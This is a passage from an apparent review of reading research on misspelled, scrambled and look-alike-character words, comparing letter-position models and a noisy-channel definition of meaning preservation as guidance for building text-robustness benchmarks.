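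The size of the benefit is uncertain. With the same words and primes, look-alike digits had an advantage of 13 milliseconds over wrong letters in the first experiment and 44 in the second. Primes and targets were both in capitals and differed only in size, so M4T3R14L may have helped partly because it looks like MATERIAL. Perea and colleagues suspect that several digits in a row would work less well, because readers would see a number.

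Readers do register the digits as numbers. In *Is VIRTU4L Larger Than VIR7UAL?*, García-Orza, Comesaña and colleagues showed people two versions of a word side by side and asked which was in larger type. The digits' values were irrelevant to the task, but people answered faster when the word in larger type contained the larger digit. They also responded differently to common and rare words, which suggests that they had recognized the words too. A digit in a word can therefore be easy to read and still be noticeable.

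### Letters that look like other letters

A letter might be a worse substitute for another letter than a digit is, because it already has its own identity. One earlier study found that *484NDON* was nearly as good a prime for *abandon* as the word itself. In the same study, look-alike letters (*HRHNDON*) had no significant advantage over dissimilar ones (*DWDNDON*), but the difference was 8 milliseconds and there were only 20 words per condition.

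*Is nevtral NEUTRAL?* (Marcet and Perea, 2016) used 80 words per condition and did find an effect. People responded to NEUTRAL in 603 milliseconds after the word itself, 613 after *nevtral* and 624 after *neztral*. In a second experiment with a more similar pair of letters, people responded to DENTISTA (dentist) in 606 milliseconds after both *dentista* and *dentjsta*, and 625 after *dentgsta*. All four misspellings replace one letter, but *dentjsta* caused no measurable loss of priming.

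That result applies to strings shown only briefly. When a string stays on the screen, people have time to see which letter it contains. Marcet and Perea mention an earlier experiment of this type in which ordinary readers accepted *viotin* as a word no more often than *viocin*, although the *t* looks much more like the *l* of *violin*. For continuous text, the best evidence is still the 1975 experiment in which replacing letters with similar-looking ones doubled reading time and replacing them with dissimilar ones tripled it. A wrong letter disrupts reading less when it resembles the right one, but the disruption can still be large.

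Two letters can also look like one. In *Can I Order a Burger at rnacdonalds.com?*, Marcet and Perea replaced *m* with *rn* and *d* with *cl*, giving strings like *docurnento* for the Spanish *documento*. In the Tahoma font, responses took 573 milliseconds after the intact word, 576 after *docurnento* and 595 after *docusnento*. In Calibri, which leaves more space between letters, the figures were 604, 610 and 620, so the look-alike's advantage over *docusnento* shrank from 19 milliseconds to 10.

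Each of these strings is two edits from *documento*, so edit distance can't distinguish them. The effect of the font is harder to deal with, because a benchmark stores characters but not the font they are displayed in. A test item that looks like *documento* in one font may be an obvious misspelling in another.

### Added accents

Adding accents leaves the base letter intact. In *Rëâdīńg wõrdš wîth ōrńåmêńtš*, Duñabeitia, Perea and Labusch (2023) added marks that don't belong in Spanish spelling to at least three letters of five-letter words, turning *amigo* (friend) into *ãmîgô*. They showed 44 students each string for 750 milliseconds, then asked which of two letters had been in it. Accuracy was 96.0% for plain words and 94.7% for accented ones, and response times were 690 and 688 milliseconds. Made-up strings showed the same small loss of accuracy, so readers seem to discount the marks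 while identifying letters, without needing to know the word.

The students only had to find a letter, and three-quarters of a second is plenty of time to read a short word. Two experiments that required people to recognize words found a small delay. An extra mark, as in *chēval* for the French *cheval* (horse), slowed people by about 11 milliseconds, and *clóck* was 7 milliseconds less effective than *clock* as a prime. Even so, *ãmîgô* replaces three of the five letters in *amigo*, and it's hard to think of another way to do that with so little harm.

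This applies only to marks that have no function in the language. In Spanish, adding an accent changes *papa* (potato) to *papá* (father), so anyone who builds a benchmark by adding accents at random has to know which ones its readers use.

### Unicode's list of confusable characters

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, assigns different numbers to the Latin *a* and the Cyrillic *а*, although most fonts draw them identically. If one replaces the other, a program that computes edit distance will count a substitution that readers can't see.

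The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of such confusable characters, mainly so that software can catch web addresses and user names that imitate others. The list maps each character to a prototype of one or more characters. The Cyrillic letter maps to the Latin *a*, zero to the capital O, and *m* to the pair *rn*. To compare two strings, a program replaces every character that has a prototype with its prototype and checks whether the results match. *Document* becomes *docurnent*, and *docurnent* stays as it is, so the program reports that the two are confusable.

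The list covers characters that people could mistake for one another, which is a much stricter criterion than legibility. It doesn't link 4 with A or 3 with E, because people can easily tell these apart, and *ãmîgô* doesn't match *amigo*. A match is thus good evidence that a change could go unnoticed, but the lack of one is little evidence that people can't read the word. The list also can't account for the font, which partly determines how closely *rn* resembles *m*.

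A match also does not guarantee that the message is the same. The program converts both *modern* and *modem* to *rnodern*, so it classifies them as confusable. But a reader who mistakes one for the other has read the wrong word, just as with *trial* and *trail*.

### Asking people what they can read

The Unicode list doesn't cover the large range between characters that nobody can tell apart and those that make a word unreadable. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* studies this range using LEGIT, a collection of human judgements. The researchers took 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters and replaced some letters in each with similar-looking characters from more than 100 scripts. They varied the share of letters replaced and how closely the replacements resembled the originals.

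Paid online annotators saw two altered versions of the same word side by side, without the original. They could pick the more legible version, or answer that both were equally legible or that neither was legible. The researchers assumed that a version someone picked was legible, and drew no conclusion about the other one. Over three rounds, they reduced the difference in how heavily the two versions were altered, to gather judgements near the limit of legibility.

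Three annotators judged each pair in the test set. All three gave the same answer for 49% of the pairs, and two of the three agreed on another 44%. The researchers take this as a sign that the task is well defined. If annotators had answered at random, all three would have agreed on about 6% of pairs and at least two on 62%, so the 49% unanimous agreement is more impressive than the 93% agreement between at least two.

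The researchers then trained a program originally built to read text in images. It receives a picture of the altered word next to the original and produces a score that should be above zero if the word is legible and higher for the version that annotators preferred. Its F1 score, which combines the share of words it labelled legible that really were legible with the share of all legible words it found, was 0.91. It picked the more legible of two versions 86% of the time.

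A simpler model used only the share of letters replaced and how far down the ranking of look-alikes the replacements came. Its F1 score was 0.665, slightly worse than the 0.677 from calling every word legible, mainly because it had no information about which characters the reader sees or where in the word they are. Four accented vowels may be easier to read than one strange symbol in place of the first letter.

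However, the F1 scores exaggerate the contrast. The simple model's accuracy was 68%, compared with 51% for calling every word legible, and the model picked the more legible of two versions 74% of the time. So the amount of replacement helps predict legibility, but not nearly well enough to decide which items belong in a benchmark.

The 0.91 is also less impressive than it looks beside 0.677. The program's reported accuracy, precision and recall are possible only if about 70% of the test words were legible, whereas the figures for the simple baselines imply about half. If 70% of the words are legible, calling every word legible gives an F1 score of 0.82 and an accuracy of 70%. The program's accuracy of 87% is clearly better, but its F1 score fell to 0.73 on words with more than 40% of their letters replaced.

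A method that needed no training compared images of the original and replacement characters pixel by pixel and was correct on 79% of the words. For look-alike characters, a benchmark builder could therefore improve on edit distance by measuring how different the characters look.

The researchers describe LEGIT as a lower bound on legibility because its annotators saw single words, while readers normally have a sentence to help them. But the annotators also spent only about two seconds on each pair and never had to say what the word was, so LEGIT records whether people thought they could read a word rather than how often they identified it correctly. The researchers excluded three-letter words because *ban* would pass as a legible version of *man*. Four-letter words can have the same problem, since annotators would have called *form* a legible version of *farm*.

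## Models of letter order as measures of distance

A large benchmark contains too many altered words to test them all on readers, so a formula has to classify most of them as meaning-preserving or not. Edit distance does this badly. To explain results like the transposed-letter effect, psychologists built models that compare a string with a word and return a match score. If those scores tracked how well people read the altered words, a benchmark could use them instead of edit distance.

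The simplest scheme gives each letter a numbered slot and counts the slots where the string and the word have the same letter. The interactive activation model of 1981, which influenced much of the later work, coded letters this way. Osth and Zhang (2023), in *Integrating word-form representations with global similarity computation in recognition memory*, divide the count by the length of the longer string. JUGDE and JUPTE then both score 3/5 against JUDGE, although people mistake JUGDE for the word far more often. JUADGE scores only 2/6, because the extra A pushes three letters into the wrong slots. Later models make the slots less strict or do not use them.

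### Letters with uncertain positions

*The Overlap Model* (Gomez, Ratcliff and Perea, 2008) assumes that a reader who has only just seen a string may know it contains a D without being sure whether the D came third or fourth. The model therefore spreads each letter over neighbouring positions in a bell curve centred on its true place. The D in JUGDE is in fourth place, but part of its curve lies over third place, where JUDGE has its D.

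The contribution of one letter, in the notation of Osth and Zhang, is

*m* = Φ((*k* + 0.5 − *l*) / σ) − Φ((*k* − 0.5 − *l*) / σ)

Here *k* is the letter's position in the word, *l* is its position in the string, σ is the width of its curve, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. *m* is the part of the curve that falls in the right slot. A letter missing from the string contributes nothing, and the match score is the sum of *m* over all the letters of the word.

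Gomez and colleagues found the widths by fitting the model to experiments. For one experiment, the width was 0.40 positions for the first letter and 1.09, 1.18, 1.66 and 1.74 for the other four. With these values, JUGDE gets 0.78 for its J, 0.35 for its U, 0.20 for its D, and 0.23 each for its G and E, for a total of 1.79. JUDGE scores 1.93 against itself, so JUGDE reaches 93% of the maximum. JUPTE has no D or G and reaches 71%.

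In that experiment, a meaningless five-letter string appeared for 60 milliseconds, a mask covered it, and people chose which of two strings they had seen. The model turns the scores into a probability of choosing correctly:

P(correct) = *T*ᵃ / (*T*ᵃ + *F*ᵃ)

*T* is the score of the correct string, *F* is the score of the wrong one, and *a* is another fitted number, here 3.94. When the wrong string had the third and fourth letters swapped, as JUGDE does, the formula gives 57% correct and people got 58%. Guessing would give 50%, so people could barely tell an inner swap from the original. When the same two letters were replaced instead, the formula gives 80% and people got 77%.

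A benchmark contains words of all lengths, and fitting a separate width for every position would be impractical. Gomez and colleagues found that a rule with two fitted numbers, *d* and *r*, works nearly as well:

σ = *d*(1 − e^(−(*l* − 0.5)/*r*))

The width rises quickly after the first letter and then levels off. To compare strings of different lengths, they stretched the shorter one until both covered the same space.

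### Letters in relative order

The overlap model still measures how far each letter is from its proper place, counted from the start of the word. In *The Spatial Coding Model of Visual Word Identification*, Colin Davis (2010) instead looks at whether the letters are in the right places relative to one another. In *wetbrain*, every letter of *brain* is three places too far right, but the five letters are still in the right order with no gaps between them.

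The calculation starts by subtracting each letter's position in the word from its position in the string. For JUGDE, the differences are 0 for J, U and E, +1 for D and −1 for G. Each letter then contributes according to how close its difference is to the shift that lines up the letters best. With a bonus for each correct end letter, the score is

*S* = (max over *p* of Σ *g*(*d* − *p*) + *f* + *e*) / (*n* + 2)

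In this formula, *d* is a letter's difference, *p* is the common shift, and *n* is the length of the word. The function *g* is a bell curve with a peak of 1. The bonus *f* is 1 if the first letters match and 0 if they don't, and the bonus *e* works the same way for the last letters.

In Davis's examples, a letter one place out of line contributes about 0.6. The letters of JUGDE therefore contribute 3 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 4.2. Adding both bonuses and dividing by 7 gives a score of 0.89. UJDGE also gets 4.2 for its letters, but it loses the bonus for the first letter and scores 0.74.

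Davis's full model feeds these scores into a simulated competition between words, in which letters that don't fit a word also count against it.

### Pairs of letters

Open-bigram models drop positions altogether. An open bigram is an ordered pair of letters that need not be adjacent, and a word of *n* different letters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them. JUDGE has ten: JU, JD, JG, JE, UD, UG, UE, DG, DE and GE. A simple match score is

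*B* = (pairs that the string shares with the word) / (pairs in the word)

JUGDE keeps nine of the ten ordered letter pairs in JUDGE and has GD instead of DG. JUPTE keeps three (JU, JE and UE), and JUGE keeps the six that don't involve D. JUADGE keeps all ten, because inserting a letter never changes the order of the others, so by this count it is as close to JUDGE as JUDGE itself.

Adelman and Trifonova point out that this is wrong, since primes with an extra letter are less effective than intact ones. Jonathan Grainger and Walter van Heuven's 2003 model avoids the problem by counting only pairs with at most two letters between them. JUDGE then has nine pairs, because J and E are too far apart. In JUADGE, the extra letter also puts J too far from G and U too far from E, so seven of the nine remain.

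Once the limit applies, Davis and Lupker's reversed strings, like *cetupmor* for COMPUTER, share no pairs with the word, so they score no higher than unrelated strings. Yet they worked as primes in two of the three tasks.

### Six misspellings of *judge*

The table compares the measures on the strings discussed so far and on JUDEG, which swaps the last two letters. The model scores are calculated from the formulas above. The overlap scores are given as a share of the intact word's score. The table omits overlap scores for JUGE and JUADGE because comparing strings of different lengths requires the extra stretching step.

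| String | Edit distance | Pairs kept, no limit | Pairs kept, with limit | Overlap model | Spatial coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUGDE | 2 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| JUPTE | 2 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 9 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| JUGE | 1 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 9 | – | 0.74 |
| JUADGE | 1 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 9 | – | 0.89 |
| UJDGE | 2 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| JUDEG | 2 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

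All the models distinguish JUGDE from JUPTE, which edit distance can't do. They account less well for the position of a swap. Swaps at the beginning of a word slowed the Durham students most, followed by swaps at the end and then inner swaps. Counting letter pairs without a limit gives all three the same score. Counting them with the limit scores swaps at the beginning and end as equally bad, and worse than inner swaps. Spatial coding has the same weakness.

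Some open-bigram models give the first letter more weight. One by Carol Whitney and Yuval Marton adds pairs for the edges of the word, so JUDGE also has a pair for "starts with J" and one for "ends with E". If these were added to the full set of ten, JUGDE would keep 11 of the 12 pairs and UJDGE would keep 10. JUDEG would also keep 10, so swaps at either end of the word would still count equally.

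The overlap model does distinguish them, and it rates UJDGE as by far the worst string. But it rates JUDEG as milder than JUGDE, and people in the 60-millisecond experiment noticed swaps at the end more often than it predicted. It also rates UJDGE as much worse than JUPTE, whereas in continuous text, replacing inner letters with dissimilar ones slowed people much more than swapping the first two.

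The task probably explains much of this. The fitted widths come from people choosing between two strings, so the overlap score estimates how easily readers confuse an altered string with the original, and therefore whether a change goes unnoticed. Most people can tell UJDGE from JUDGE at a glance, but they can also work out that it is meant to be JUDGE.

For a benchmark that needs a quick ranking of swaps, spatial coding looks like the best of these measures because it ranks inner swaps above swaps at either end. But the gaps between its scores mean little. The scores for UJDGE and JUPTE differ by only 0.03, while the corresponding reading times in running text were about 1.6 and 3 times normal.

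### How well the scores predict responses

Gomez and colleagues compared how well their overlap model and three others fit the error rates from four of their experiments. The correlation was 0.93 for the overlap model, 0.85 for Whitney's open-bigram model, 0.66 for an earlier version of Davis's model and 0.59 for Grainger and van Heuven's.

The comparison favored the overlap model, because its widths were fitted to the same data while the other models ran with standard settings. Gomez and colleagues warn against using the comparison to reject the other models. They also report Davis's suggestion to subtract a constant from his model's score whenever the first letters differed, which raised its correlation to 0.90. Much of his model's disadvantage therefore came from one missing assumption about first letters.

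The priming database of Adelman and colleagues is a harder test because it includes 28 kinds of prime for words like DESIGN, with many kinds of damage to the same words. Some of its results do not fit a plain count of pairs. *Desaxign* keeps all 15 pairs of *design* but was a clearly worse prime than the intact word. *Degn* and *dewvgn* keep six pairs each, but *dewvgn* slowed responses more. Counting only pairs of letters that are close together corrects the score of *desaxign*, which then keeps 7 of 12 pairs, but *degn* and *dewvgn* still keep 3 each.

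Spatial coding scores do no better on the last two strings. By the formula above, *dewvgn*, the worse prime, scores 0.75 because its four correct letters are exactly in place, while *degn* scores just over 0.5. Both measures give credit for letters that a string shares with the word but have no penalty for wrong ones, though the priming results suggest that readers don't ignore wrong letters. A benchmark's match score should probably subtract something for each wrong letter.

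Davis's full model includes such a penalty and the competition between words, and it reproduces many priming results well. The table shows how much faster people responded after primes with one to five replaced letters than after unrelated primes, in experiments by Lupker and Davis that Davis simulated. The model measures time in processing cycles, each of which he treats as comparable to a millisecond.

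| Letters replaced | Ordinary priming, people | Ordinary priming, model | Sandwich priming, people | Sandwich priming, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 32 | 57 | 58 |
| 2 | 17 | 13 | 33 | 43 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | −7 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

The same string can thus have one match score but two very different priming effects. The simulation roughly reproduces both effects because it also models what else is on the screen. A benchmark builder who takes only the match score leaves out the part of the model that produces the difference.

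Even full models fail to predict some results. Lupker and colleagues compared primes for *hockey* that had two letters replaced at the start (*jnckey*), middle (*hojney*) or end (*hockjn*). Replacing letters at the end mattered least, which none of the models they examined predicted. Many models give extra weight to a word's outer letters, so *hojney* should have been the most effective prime.

A good fit to priming data also isn't evidence that a model works the way readers do. In *Theoretical models, educational implications, and methodological innovations*, Perea, Marcet and colleagues describe a 2022 study of neural networks that were trained on images of words and had no built-in slots, curves or pairs. These networks fitted the Adelman database as well as the better classical models. The review adds that such networks fail to reproduce many basic facts about human vision.

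Aakash Agrawal, K. V. S. Hari and S. P. Arun reached a related conclusion about jumbled words in 2020, using a model whose artificial neurons respond to letter shapes. The model's response to a string is a weighted sum of its responses to the single letters. Distances between strings in this model explained how quickly people found one string among others in a visual search and how they responded to jumbled words. A largely visual code, without a special layer for letter pairs, can therefore account for at least part of the jumbled-word effect. The model also has a practical advantage over the formulas above because its distances depend on what the letters look like, whereas the formulas treat every wrong letter as equally wrong.

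Experiments with badly scrambled primes give some support to counting shared pairs. Kelly, van Heuven and colleagues (2013), in *Is the Masked Priming Same-Different Task a Pure Measure of Prelexical Processing?*, used strings like *ifhat* for FAITH, in which no letter is in its place and no two neighbours have simply swapped. They concluded that the number of shared pairs could account for the priming these strings produced. *Ifhat* keeps six of FAITH's ten pairs, as many as JUGE keeps of JUDGE's, but it seems much harder to read, which again suggests that how well a string primes a word differs from how easily readers understand it.

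### More space and more time

If readers confuse JUGDE with JUDGE because they can't see exactly where the letters are, moving the letters apart should reduce the confusion. *A stringent test of visuospatial position uncertainty accounts of letter position coding* (Romero-Ortells, Baciero and colleagues, 2024) put each syllable of a string on its own line. In one layout the syllables formed a column, and in the other they zigzagged, with every second syllable shifted to the right. In the zigzag, the two swapped consonants of CHOLOCATE were on different lines and in different columns. A version of the overlap model adapted to this layout predicted that the transposed-letter effect would disappear.

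Readers still mistook strings with swapped letters for words when the letters were arranged in a zigzag or a column. In the zigzag layout, 40 Spanish speakers wrongly accepted 16.8% of strings like CHOLOCATE, which swaps two letters of CHOCOLATE, and 4.1% of strings like CHOTONATE, which replaces those two letters with others. In the column, the figures were 20.4% and 4.8%. Uncertainty about where letters are on the screen therefore can't fully explain the errors.

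The theories also differ in what they predict when a reader keeps looking at a string. Confusion about letter order should disappear if the curves in the overlap model narrow over time, but some should remain if shared pairs of letters keep activating the word. Romero-Ortells, Perea and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How time shapes letter position flexibility*. A string stayed on the screen, and participants could answer only when a row of blue hash marks appeared above it, after 750 or 1,500 milliseconds.

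People made more errors on swapped strings than on replaced ones, by 9.6 percentage points after 750 milliseconds and by 2.9 points after 1,500 milliseconds. In a second experiment, with 40 new participants and the critical letters in bold, the difference fell from 9.2 points to 2.0, and 18 participants showed no effect at the longer delay.

Romero-Ortells and colleagues favour a hybrid model, in which uncertainty about position causes most of the early confusion and shared letter pairs, or something similar, account for the rest. The review by Perea and colleagues supports a hybrid for other reasons. People confuse swapped digits and symbols, which suggests a general uncertainty about order, but the greater confusion for swapped letters suggests that something specific to writing also contributes.

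The small effect that remained at 1,500 milliseconds may have arisen simply because some participants decided early that CHOLOCATE was a word and waited for the signal without checking again. Romero-Ortells and colleagues argue against this because the transposed-letter effect remained at the longer delay, while common words no longer got faster responses than rare ones. But that result doesn't rule out early decisions, because people who had already decided would respond equally fast to common and rare words once the signal came.

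For a robustness test, the drop matters more than what remains. At 1,500 milliseconds, people in the first experiment wrongly accepted only 4.6% of the swapped strings. With that much time and a reason to look for errors, readers nearly always see that the letters are in the wrong order. They usually also know what the string was meant to be. Because the letter positions are no longer blurred by then, a model of blurred positions can't explain how readers know this.

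### Other words that could have been meant

Every measure so far compares a string with one word at a time. *Trail* differs from *trial* by a swap of the third and fourth letters, just as *jugde* differs from *judge*. Any formula based only on the pattern of matching letters must give both pairs the same score. Davis's table uses *trail* and TRIAL as its example of an adjacent swap, with a score of 0.89. Yet readers recover *judge* from *jugde* but read *trail* as a word in its own right.

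The difference lies in the other words that the reader knows. A noisy-channel model takes them into account. Dennis Norris and Sachiko Kinoshita proposed one in 2012, in which the channel is the early part of vision. It can garble which letters are there, what order they are in, and whether a letter is there at all. The reader stores words as ordinary sequences of letters and infers which word probably caused the evidence. In its simplest form, the inference is Bayes' rule:

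P(*w* | *x*) = P(*x* | *w*) P(*w*) / Σ P(*x* | *v*) P(*v*)

P(*w* | *x*) is the probability that the word is *w*, given the string *x*. P(*x* | *w*) is the probability of getting *x* when the word is *w*, and P(*w*) is how likely *w* was before the reader saw anything. The sum runs over every word *v* that the reader might consider, including *w*.

An example with made-up numbers illustrates how this separates the two cases. Suppose that people who mean *trial* write *trail* once in 1,000 times, that people who mean *trail* nearly always write *trail*, and that both words are equally likely. Then the probability that *trail* stands for *trial* is about 0.001/(0.001 + 1), or 0.1%. Suppose that people also write *jugde* for *judge* once in 1,000 times. Hardly any other word would be miswritten as *jugde*, so the probability that it stands for *judge* is close to 100%. The probabilities differ,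 even though the two errors are equally rare and equally similar to their base words, because *trail* is also a word that people write intentionally.

JUGE could be *judge* with a missing letter or *huge* with a wrong one, and its edit distance from each word is one. If both errors were equally common, the reader would have to choose entirely by which word suited the sentence.

### A definition based on the reader

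The calculation leads to a definition of when an altered string preserves a word, provided the model's channel is extended to include the writer as well as the reader's eyes. The extension is needed because someone who has looked at *jugde* for two seconds no longer doubts the order of its letters but still has to infer what the writer meant.

An altered string *x* preserves the word *w* for a reader *r* in a context *c* if

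P(*w* | *x*, *c*) ≥ θ

where the probability is the one that reader *r* assigns and θ is a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.95. By Bayes' rule,

P(*w* | *x*, *c*) = P(*x* | *w*) P(*w* | *c*) / Σ P(*x* | *v*) P(*v* | *c*)

This version assumes that how a word is damaged doesn't depend on the context *c*. That is reasonable for accidental typos, but it may fail for deliberate respellings, which people use more in some contexts than in others. P(*x* | *w*) would then have to become P(*x* | *w*, *c*).

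A small edit distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a perturbation to meet the definition. *ãmîgô* can meet it for a Spanish reader despite three substitutions, while *notable* does not meet it as an altered version of *not able*, although only a space is missing.

### What each term needs from data

**The damage, P(*x* | *w*).** Collections of real typing and spelling errors show how often writers turn one string into another. They are the right source for a test of accidental errors if readers know roughly which errors are common. For rarer damage, a match score could be converted into a probability, with higher scores giving higher probabilities, but researchers would have to estimate the conversion by asking people to name altered words. They can't estimate it from priming times, because participants in priming experiments never have to choose between words.

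Word counts from a large body of text give a rough estimate of the expectation, P(*w* | *c*), that ignores context. To include context, one can ask people to guess a missing word or take the probabilities from a language model.

The competitors, *v*, should be the words that the readers know. A dictionary is a good start, but names and slang belong on the list too if readers would consider them. Including too few words makes strings look safer than they are. If *huge* were missing, for example, JUGE would seem to have only one plausible reading.

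No single set of values can describe every reader *r*, so anyone who uses the definition has to name a group of readers, collect data from that group, and say what share of its members must pass the threshold.

Experiments can't set the threshold θ, because it depends on how harmful a wrong item would be. The threshold also has to be stricter for texts with many alterations. If a sentence has four altered words and a reader recovers each independently with probability 0.95, the chance of recovering all four is 81%.

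A builder who can't estimate these terms can measure recovery rates directly instead of using the formula, by showing readers the altered word in its sentence. Even if every reader names the right word, it takes 59 readers to be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar readers would do so too.

A recovery rate can also differ from the probability in the definition. Suppose every reader thinks JUGE is 60% likely to be *judge* and 40% likely to be *huge*. If they all name the more likely word, the recovery rate is 100%, even though the probability each reader gives *judge* is well below a threshold of 0.95. Asking readers how sure they are, or letting them give a second guess, would reveal this uncertainty.

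The definition also does not include time. A reader who needs ten seconds for a word may end up just as certain as one who needs half a second. Since the response to CHOLOCATE changed so much between 750 and 1,500 milliseconds, a recovery experiment should report how long people had. A benchmark for text that people skim should also limit how much the perturbation slows reading.

### From words to messages

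To get a message, a reader has to recover the words that carry it. Missing a minor word may do no harm, but a reader who can't recover *success* in *The trial was a great scsecus* misses the sentence's judgement of the trial.

Readers can recover every word and still get a different message. *Greaaat* and the respelled party name pass at any reasonable threshold because nearly everyone recovers the word, even if the spelling adds an attitude. Changes to word order also pass, so *The dog chased the cat* can become *The cat chased the dog*, which has the same five words. The definition can therefore exclude items from a benchmark, but an item that passes still needs a check that the whole sentence means the same thing as the original.

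## Context, and changes that produce a different message

Some edits of one or two characters leave no misspelling behind. The result is ordinary English with a different meaning.

| Original | Altered | Edits | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial was a great success | The trail was a great success | 2 | The subject |
| The museum is not open on Mondays | The museum is now open on Mondays | 1 | The negation disappears |
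| The lift is unusable | The lift is usable | 2 | The negation disappears |
| Send the invoice to Marian | Send the invoice to Marina | 2 | The person |
| The train leaves at 17:25 | The train leaves at 17:52 | 2 | The time |

A benchmark that allows two edits would accept all five changes. Its builder can catch the first four by rejecting any change that produces another entry on a list of words and names. A list can't catch the altered train time, because nearly every string of digits is a number that someone might have meant. A passenger who trusts the altered time arrives 27 minutes late with no reason to suspect an error. Programs that alter text at random should leave digits unchanged.

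Rejecting every change that produces another real word is a cautious rule, because readers sometimes mistake a word for one with a similar spelling.

### Reading *brunch* as *branch*

Rebecca Johnson (2009) ran two eye-tracking experiments on pairs like *calm* and *clam*, which differ only by a swap of adjacent letters. Words with such a partner, like *angel* (*angle*), took longer to read than words without one, like *alien*, but only when the sentence made either member of the pair likely. The delay came late and did not depend on which word was more common. Johnson suggested that seeing *angel* might also activate *angle* in the reader's memory, so that the two compete, or that people might sometimes misread *angel* as *angle* and have to correct themselves.

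Slattery (2009), in *Word Misperception, the Neighbor Frequency Effect, and the Role of Sentence Context*, found good evidence of misreading with pairs of words that differ in one letter, such as *brunch* and its more common neighbour *branch*. Thirty-two students read sentences whose opening words either did or did not fit the neighbour. *Branch* fits "Due to the freezing rain, the brunch was postponed a week" until the reader reaches *postponed*, but it does not fit "Everyone said the food at the brunch". For comparison, other students read the same sentences with a word like *buffet*, which has no common neighbour.

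| Opening words | Word | Readers who looked back at it | Total time on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the neighbour too | *brunch* | 21.0% | 349 ms |
| Fit the neighbour too | *buffet* | 11.3% | 296 ms |
| Don't fit the neighbour | *brunch* | 8.8% | 289 ms |
| Don't fit the neighbour | *buffet* | 6.5% | 277 ms |

The first look at the word lasted between 226 and 231 milliseconds in all four conditions, so readers had no trouble at that point. They went back later, once the rest of the sentence had stopped making sense. Slattery treats the difference in look-backs as a minimum estimate of how often people misread the word, which is about 10% of the time when the neighbour fitted and 2% when it didn't. It is a minimum because readers who never notice the mistake have no reason to look back. Slattery wrote the endings so that readers would notice it, but many everyday sentences have no such ending.

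Choi and Gordon (2012) tested letter swaps in word previews. When the preview of *scared* was *sacred*, readers could skip the word much as they did with a correct preview, but they slowed down just afterwards, presumably because *sacred* made no sense in the sentence. Readers skipped common words more often than rare ones when the preview was correct, but not when it was a non-word such as *bilnk* for *blink*. Readers can therefore initially accept a swap that produces a real word when they would not accept a misspelling.

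These experiments show why real-word errors are difficult to use in a robustness test. If *trail* replaces *trial* in a report about a court, some readers will read the printed word and others will read *trial* without noticing the error. The altered text then means different things to different readers, so a single benchmark label will be incorrect for some of them.

### How many English words collide

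The rule in the Cambridge email ignores the order of a word's inner letters, so *form* and *from* count as the same word. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted how often this happens in the British National Corpus, which contains about 100 million words of British English. They put the inner letters of every distinct word in alphabetical order and looked for words that had become identical. Out of 1,094,782 distinct words, 1,372 (about 0.12%) merged into 681 forms. When they sorted the end letters too, the number of merging words rose to 13,904, so keeping the first and last letters in place prevents most merges.

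Collisions are more common in running text than the 0.12% suggests. Sperduti and Moreo counted every string between two spaces as a word, which gave them a vocabulary of over a million, far more than a dictionary lists. The words that collide include some very common ones, such as *from*, *could*, *there* and *three*. The 1,372 colliding words occur an average of 1,828 times each in the corpus, for a total of 2.5 million occurrences, or about one word in 40.

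Context usually settles which word is meant. Sperduti and Moreo tested this with BERT, a language model from 2018 that can estimate which word belongs in a gap. They removed the ambiguous word from each sentence and checked whether BERT scored the original word above the words that merge with it. BERT did so in 96.58% of 2.55 million sentences.

BERT's accuracy varied widely between words. It was right 99.9% of the time for *cloud*, whose rival is *could*, and 99.7% for *form*. It was right only 47.5% of the time for *enquire*, because it often chose the name *Enrique*, and 39.1% for *spectre*, whose rival is *sceptre*. Both scores are below the 50% expected by chance. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but some sentences don't give enough context to identify the word, and Sperduti and Moreo found some that they thought would be hard for people too.

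The test was also easier than reading scrambled text, because the rest of each sentence was intact. A reader of a whole paragraph of jumbled words has to work out the context as well as each word. Even in clean text, Pelli and Tillman attributed only 22% of reading speed to context.

A low overall rate of collisions can still do damage because collisions cluster by subject. The word *trial* is rare in a collection of recipes but may be the most frequent noun in a collection of court reports, and every item with that swap has the same fault.

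The other reason is that a benchmark is more likely to count an item as a failure if the item's meaning has changed. Suppose a program alters 1,000 sentences and changes the meaning of 10. A good classifier correctly changes its label for 8 of those 10 and wrongly changes it for 12 of the other 990. The benchmark counts all 20 as failures, so the 1% of items that were faulty produce 40% of the reported failures. An attack program that keeps only the alterations that change the classifier's label would keep these same 20.

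### The judge returned to the trail

Context can make a real word as doubtful as a misspelling. The noisy-channel definition of a preserved word shows how much context this takes. With only two candidates, it comes down to a multiplication:

odds that the writer meant *trial* = (odds from the context) × P(*trail* | *trial*) / P(*trail* | *trail*)

In the earlier example, people write *trail* once for every 1,000 times they mean *trial*, so the fraction is about 1/1,000. The odds from the context in this table are invented.

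| Sentence | Odds from the context, *trial* to *trail* | Odds after seeing *trail* | Probability that the writer meant *trial* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge adjourned the trail until Monday | 100,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| After lunch, the judge returned to the trail | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The trail was a great success | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

A footpath cannot be adjourned, so the first sentence keeps its message despite the error. In the second, the context strongly favours *trial*, but judges do go for walks, and the printed word is equally strong evidence for a walk. A reader who weighed the evidence properly could not tell which was meant. To pass a threshold of 95%, the context would have to favour *trial* by 19,000 to 1. Few sentences favour one word that strongly, so rejecting changes that produce real words is a sensible default.

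The calculation assumes that the reader has seen the letters clearly. Suppose instead that a hurried reader gets the order of two inner letters wrong one time in ten. Seeing *trail* then favours that word by only about 9 to 1. In the second sentence, the context outweighs this evidence, and the combined odds favour *trial* by about 110 to 1, a probability of 99%. The hurried reader confidently reads *trial*, while the careful reader is stuck. The swap could therefore appear to preserve the meaning in a recovery test that flashes sentences briefly, but not in one without a time limit.

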